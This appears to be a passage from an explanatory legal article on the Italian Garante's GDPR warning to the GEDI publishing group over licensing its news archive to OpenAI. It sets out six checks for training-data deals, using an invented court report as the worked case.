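The five companies deciding whether to hand over the articles were based in Italy, so the Garante would have been GEDI's lead authority even if the transfer to OpenAI's Irish subsidiary made the case cross-border. The Court of Rome later annulled the ChatGPT fine because OpenAI's lead authority was in Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls that judgment a procedural defeat that amounted in practice to a defeat on the merits. GEDI could not use the court's reasoning about OpenAI's Irish establishment as a similar defence.

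The Garante could assess OpenAI's plans as the purpose for which GEDI would disclose the data, but a case against OpenAI for using the data would normally have belonged to the Irish authority. The warning also did not stop OpenAI from collecting GEDI's freely accessible articles from the web. The Garante had dealt with that problem in a May 2024 note that suggested how website operators could prevent others from harvesting personal data to train AI. In both cases it addressed the organisation that held the data, which it could usually reach more easily than the developer.

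### GEDI's reply and what followed

GEDI replied that the agreement did not involve selling personal data and that it hoped for a constructive dialogue with the Garante. According to Tech Monitor, it said it had not launched the project and would give OpenAI no editorial content until "the reviews underway" were complete. Whether GEDI sold personal data matters little legally, because it would still have disclosed the personal data in every article it supplied, even if it was paid for journalism.

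GEDI's statement that nothing had started is also hard to reconcile with the original announcement in September, when John Elkann, then its chairman, said that "from today" ChatGPT users would be able to rely on articles from GEDI's publications. He may have been describing links to pages that were already public, or announcing the service too early. GEDI's later statement is more specific, and a false one would have been risky while the Garante was investigating, but no published inspection confirms it.

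On the day of the announcement, Hersey (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Italian plan in doubt as watchdog warns GEDI over content deal* that the deal was in doubt and that similar agreements elsewhere could raise the same concerns. As of late 2026, the Garante does not appear to have published another decision on the agreement, and neither company appears to have announced that the project has started or been cancelled. Digital Policy Alert still lists the case as under investigation. There is therefore no public evidence that GEDI found a version of the deal that satisfied the Garante.

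On 23 March 2026, K Group, which owns the Greek media company Antenna Group, announced that it had acquired all of GEDI from Exor. According to LaPresse (2026), the purchase included la Repubblica, three radio stations and HuffPost Italia, but not La Stampa, which GEDI had agreed to sell to another Italian publisher, the SAE Group. GEDI's board resigned the same day, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. By August, Gambaro (2026), in *Il canale stretto del Gruppo greco Antenna*, was describing Antenna as la Repubblica's new publisher.

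A company remains the same legal entity when its shares are sold, so the warning still applies to any of the five companies that Antenna took over. Those companies also keep their contracts, unless the terms provide otherwise. The SAE Group, however, planned to buy La Stampa through a newly created company, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, and the Garante could not have warned a company that did not yet exist. If that company wanted to supply La Stampa's archive to an AI developer, it would face the same objections under the GDPR and could hardly claim to be unaware of them. The published accounts of the sales do not mention what happens to either newspaper's part of the OpenAI agreement.

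## Checking a training-data deal before any data moves

The Garante told GEDI what was wrong with its plan, but it has not published an example of a deal it would accept. Publishers and developers have to work out what an acceptable deal looks like from the GDPR, the Garante's other decisions and an opinion on AI models that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted three weeks after the Garante's warning to GEDI. These sources suggest six checks, which the publisher should finish before it sends any files. The order matters because each answer limits the choices at the next step.

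An invented court report can serve as a test case. In 2011 a newspaper named a bookkeeper who was on trial for stealing from her employer. It mentioned that the judge had postponed a hearing because the bookkeeper was having treatment for cancer. The report is still in the archive.

### 1. Separate retrieval from training

If a publisher only wants a chatbot's users to find its news, retrieval is enough. The publisher can keep the report about the bookkeeper on its own servers, send a passage when it is relevant to a user's question, and stop if she objects. It can also leave old court reports out of the service.

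Training requires a bulk copy and is much harder to undo than search, so it should have its own contract, or at least its own list of articles, price and end date. The publisher can then drop training without losing the search service.

A clause that lets the developer use articles to "improve its services" can turn a retrieval deal into a training deal. The same can happen if the contract doesn't cover the passages left in the developer's logs after a chatbot answers a question. A developer that asks for fifty years of back issues to answer questions about current news probably wants them for training.

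### 2. Decide who is the controller for each use

The parties should settle their roles before processing starts, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). They can do this by listing every operation, from selecting articles to answering users' questions, and naming the company that decides why and how each one happens.

The publisher is the controller for the transfer, and the developer is the controller for its own training. The roles are less clear for retrieval. In a narrow retrieval deal, the developer might be just a processor, a company that handles data only on the controller's instructions. If the two companies design a news assistant together, they may be joint controllers. They must then agree who answers the bookkeeper's requests, though she can still send them to either company.

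Calling the developer a processor in the contract doesn't make it one if it is also allowed to train its own models on the data, because under the GDPR the role depends on who actually decides the purpose of the processing. Another warning sign is a parent company signing alone for newspapers that its subsidiaries own. Which company is a controller and which is a processor also affects which country's authority can act against each of them.

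### 3. Find a legal basis and test the new purpose

Both companies will usually rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users could qualify, but "advancing AI" would probably be too vague. Authorities should also expect to learn what type of model the developer is building, what it should be able to do and whether the developer plans to sell it. The publisher needs the same information for its own assessment, so it should not go ahead if the developer refuses to provide it.

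The use of personal data must also be necessary. If a developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data, the EDPB considers the processing unnecessary. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with fake ones, particularly for language models, where the content often matters less than the language. A model can learn good Italian from an article that doesn't contain the bookkeeper's real name, but replacing it would protect her only partly, because a reader could still use her employer, the town and the date of the trial to find the original article.

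The companies then have to weigh their interest against her rights. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean she could reasonably expect that use.

The publisher should also test whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) GDPR lists five factors: the link between the purposes, the context in which the data were collected, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards. Reporting a trial has little to do with building a commercial model, the bookkeeper has no relationship with the developer, and the data concern a crime and an illness. Retrieval is more likely to be compatible because it still informs readers about the news. Training on a recipe column signed by its author would also be easier to justify. The EDPB's opinion mentions this test but does not apply it, so publishers have no agreed European answer.

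A publisher might consider paying people for their agreement. The Garante's decision no. 704 (2024) concerned Hoda, the Milan company behind the data-trading platform Weople. Hoda said it returned about 90% of the value of users' data to them. The Garante considered consent a more suitable legal basis than a contract, but worried that only people with enough money would feel free to refuse. An offer to share the licence fee with the bookkeeper would therefore need its own risk analysis, and she could withdraw her consent later.

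The companies should date and keep these assessments. The EDPB expects controllers to assess and document legitimate interest at the outset. It is a safer authority to cite than the Garante's finding that OpenAI documented its legal basis too late, because the Rome court annulled the decision containing that finding.

### 4. Find an Article 9 exception or remove the sensitive data

Even if the bookkeeper gave explicit consent for the mention of her cancer treatment, Article 10 would still restrict the use of the theft charge. The publisher should leave the report about her out of the training set or make it truly anonymous.

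For a whole archive, this means filtering. In an invented example, the archive contains 1,000,000 articles, 50,000 of which hold sensitive data. The filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| Articles | Withheld | Sent to the developer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With sensitive data | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Without sensitive data | 19,000 | 931,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 66,500 | 933,500 | 1,000,000 |

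The filter withholds 19,000 harmless articles and lets 2,500 sensitive ones through. Staff could check the 66,500 withheld articles and recover the harmless ones, but they would have to read the other 933,500 to find the sensitive ones the filter missed. Reading those at two minutes each would take one person about 18 years of full-time work.

A small quality check can be misleading too. Only about one in 370 of the articles sent is sensitive, so about three in four random samples of 100 would contain none. A sample of 3,000 would contain about eight, enough to show that the filter misses some.

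The 2,500 articles could affect the legality of the whole transfer. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's highest court on cases where a company collects sensitive and harmless data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection. The ban on processing sensitive data then covers the entire set "if it contains at least one sensitive data item" for which no exception applies. A publisher cannot separate sensitive articles it has failed to find, though it could argue that its articles are separable because each is its own file.

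The publisher has to filter out sensitive data before the transfer. Hoda argued that it did not want such data and deleted any that arrived. The Garante replied that collecting the data and storing them until the company classified them was already unlawful. A developer that promises to clean an archive after receiving it would face the same objection.

A German court has read Article 9 less strictly. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a summary review, the court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis and held that users had manifestly made public the sensitive details in their own public posts. For details about other people, it held that Article 9's ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal, much as with search engines.

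On that view, the 2,500 missed articles would not make the training unlawful if the developer acted on requests. But the ruling came in urgent proceedings, does not bind the Garante, and is hard to reconcile with the rule on mixed datasets. Meta had also told its users about the plan and let them object, whereas the bookkeeper posted nothing and may not know the report still exists.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the law in its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88c GDPR would have expressly allowed developers to rely on legitimate interest for AI training, subject to people's overriding rights and to safeguards such as a right to object. A new Article 9(2)(k) would have made an exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). Developers would have had to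 try to keep such data out and, in principle, remove any they found. The exception would have helped with the 2,500 missed articles, but not with the criminal-offence data that Article 10 covers.

The member states rejected Article 88c in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, although the EDPB and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor had supported it with added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). The compromise text left only a recital on the subject, which explains the law but lacks the force of an article, according to Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*. The EU adopted the package's separate changes to the AI Act in July 2026 (Orlando and Zampone, 2026, in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*), but the GDPR proposal had not become law by then. Before signing, a publisher should check whether the EU has since amended the GDPR, and should not base a deal on a proposed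 exception.

### 5. Inform the people named

The publisher and the developer can both meet their duties to inform people with one notice if it names both companies, lists the newspapers and years involved, states plainly that the developer will train models, and explains how to object and by when.

The bookkeeper may have moved or changed her name since 2011. A public notice may be the only way to reach her, but the EDPB warns developers to rely on the disproportionate-effort exception only if they meet all its conditions. A publisher should record why it cannot reach certain groups, and it should write to the people it can reach, including its own contributors and anyone who has asked it to correct, update or de-index a story. They have already shown that they care what happens to the article, and the publisher probably still has their addresses.

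The EDPB also suggests running campaigns in several media and giving more detail about the datasets than the GDPR requires. If an archive that names hundreds of thousands of people draws only three objections, the most likely reason is that hardly anyone saw the notice.

### 6. Make objection and erasure work after the transfer

The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, and letting people opt out in advance without giving a reason. The bookkeeper could then ask the publisher to leave her report out without explaining her illness again.

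For later deletion requests, the contract should require the developer to delete the article from its stored copies and retrieval index within a fixed number of days, confirm this in writing and leave the article out of future training. Both companies need to keep the same permanent identifier for each article, because the developer may otherwise be unable to find all the pieces it has split an article into. The publisher also has to pass on corrections, such as news of an acquittal.

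ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training. The developer can filter the chatbot's answers so that they do not connect the bookkeeper with the trial, and the EDPB suggests letting people report answers that reproduce their data. But a filter does not change the model's parameters. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If the developer cannot show that the chance is insignificant, it should assume that the bookkeeper's rights also apply to the model.

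The publisher and the developer can test the removal procedure before any real data moves. The publisher sends a few invented articles, asks for one to be removed, and checks whether the search service still finds it. The developer then shows how it would keep that article out of the next training run. A promise to delete "where technically feasible" is a bad sign, as is a duty to delete that ends with the contract while the model stays in use.

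The developer has a commercial reason to check the deal before any data moves. If it trains a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the affected data. Where that is impossible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate.

### What the developer must check about its supplier

A developer cannot leave these checks to the publisher. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to assess whether the original developer trained it unlawfully, looking at the source of the data and any findings by an authority or court. The EDPB's opinion does not set out the same duty for a company that buys an archive, but it bases the duty on the principle that each controller must be able to show that its own processing is lawful, and that principle also applies to a buyer of data.

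The Garante has already enforced that principle against companies that bought marketing lists. According to its *Relazione 2024* (2025), it fined an interactive television company €842,062, partly because the company used editable spreadsheets to store proof of the consents its list suppliers had gathered. It also ordered a water purifier seller to delete purchased data after finding that the company had not checked its supplier.

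An AI developer should ask for the publisher's impact assessment, the filter's test results, the public notice and any correspondence with a regulator. The EDPB points out that Italian law forbids the use of personal data processed in breach of data protection rules. A developer could therefore pay for an archive and then be unable to use it.

### Three other publishers' deals with OpenAI

Other European publishers made similar agreements before GEDI did. The German group Axel Springer announced its deal in December 2023. ChatGPT would summarise and link to articles, some of them behind paywalls, from titles including Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt, and OpenAI would also use the group's content for training. The French newspaper Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa, which publishes El País, announced deals in March 2024 that also covered both attributed summaries and training.

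None of the companies has published its contract. The announcements mainly cover attribution, links and the value of journalism, and omit the legal basis for using the data of people in the news and how those people can object. Le Monde said its deal excluded photographs and news agency material. This is probably because others hold rights in them, but excluding photographs also removes a source of sensitive data that a text filter would miss.

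No data protection authority appears to have published a measure against any of the three deals, though that does not mean the authorities approved them. Those deals were more open about training than GEDI's announcement was, but they raise the same questions under Articles 9 and 10. The Garante may therefore have intervened more because it was ready to act early than because GEDI's contract was unusual.

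### Licensed and scraped articles

Publishers can object that regulators burden the data sources they can see, such as licensing deals. Much of the case against GEDI came from its own impact assessment. A company that scrapes articles, copying them from the web automatically, needs no partner and may leave no public record. Scraping also supplies far more data than licensing. According to Chiara, OpenAI told the Garante that 99% of the data for ChatGPT's initial training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages, and 1% from licensed data. If a warning stops a licensing deal, the developer may still have copies of the publisher's open articles, without paying for them or agreeing to delete anything.

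Scrapers need a legal basis too. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024) states this expressly and adds that controllers normally publish personal data for purposes other than AI training. The Garante has also acted on this position, declaring Clearview AI's scraping unlawful and pursuing a ChatGPT case that concerned a model trained mostly on public data.

This answers the claim that the law favours scraping, but not the complaint about enforcement. A court overturned the ChatGPT fine, and a regulator can question an Italian publisher much more easily than it can trace what a foreign company's software has copied. Licensing also deserves some of the extra attention, because a deal can give a developer complete, neatly labelled articles that scrapers cannot reach. If the bookkeeper's report is behind a paywall, it may first enter a training set through a licence.

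If the report is freely accessible, refusing a licence does little to protect her. The Garante's *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa* (2024) suggests that website operators put content behind registration, prohibit scraping in their terms, limit unusual traffic, and use the robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. The Garante accepts that none of these measures is fully effective and does not make them compulsory. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and blocking OpenAI's crawler does not stop OpenAI from using a copy made by Common Crawl. For old court reports, registration is the stronger option, provided the publisher asks readers only for the personal data it needs.
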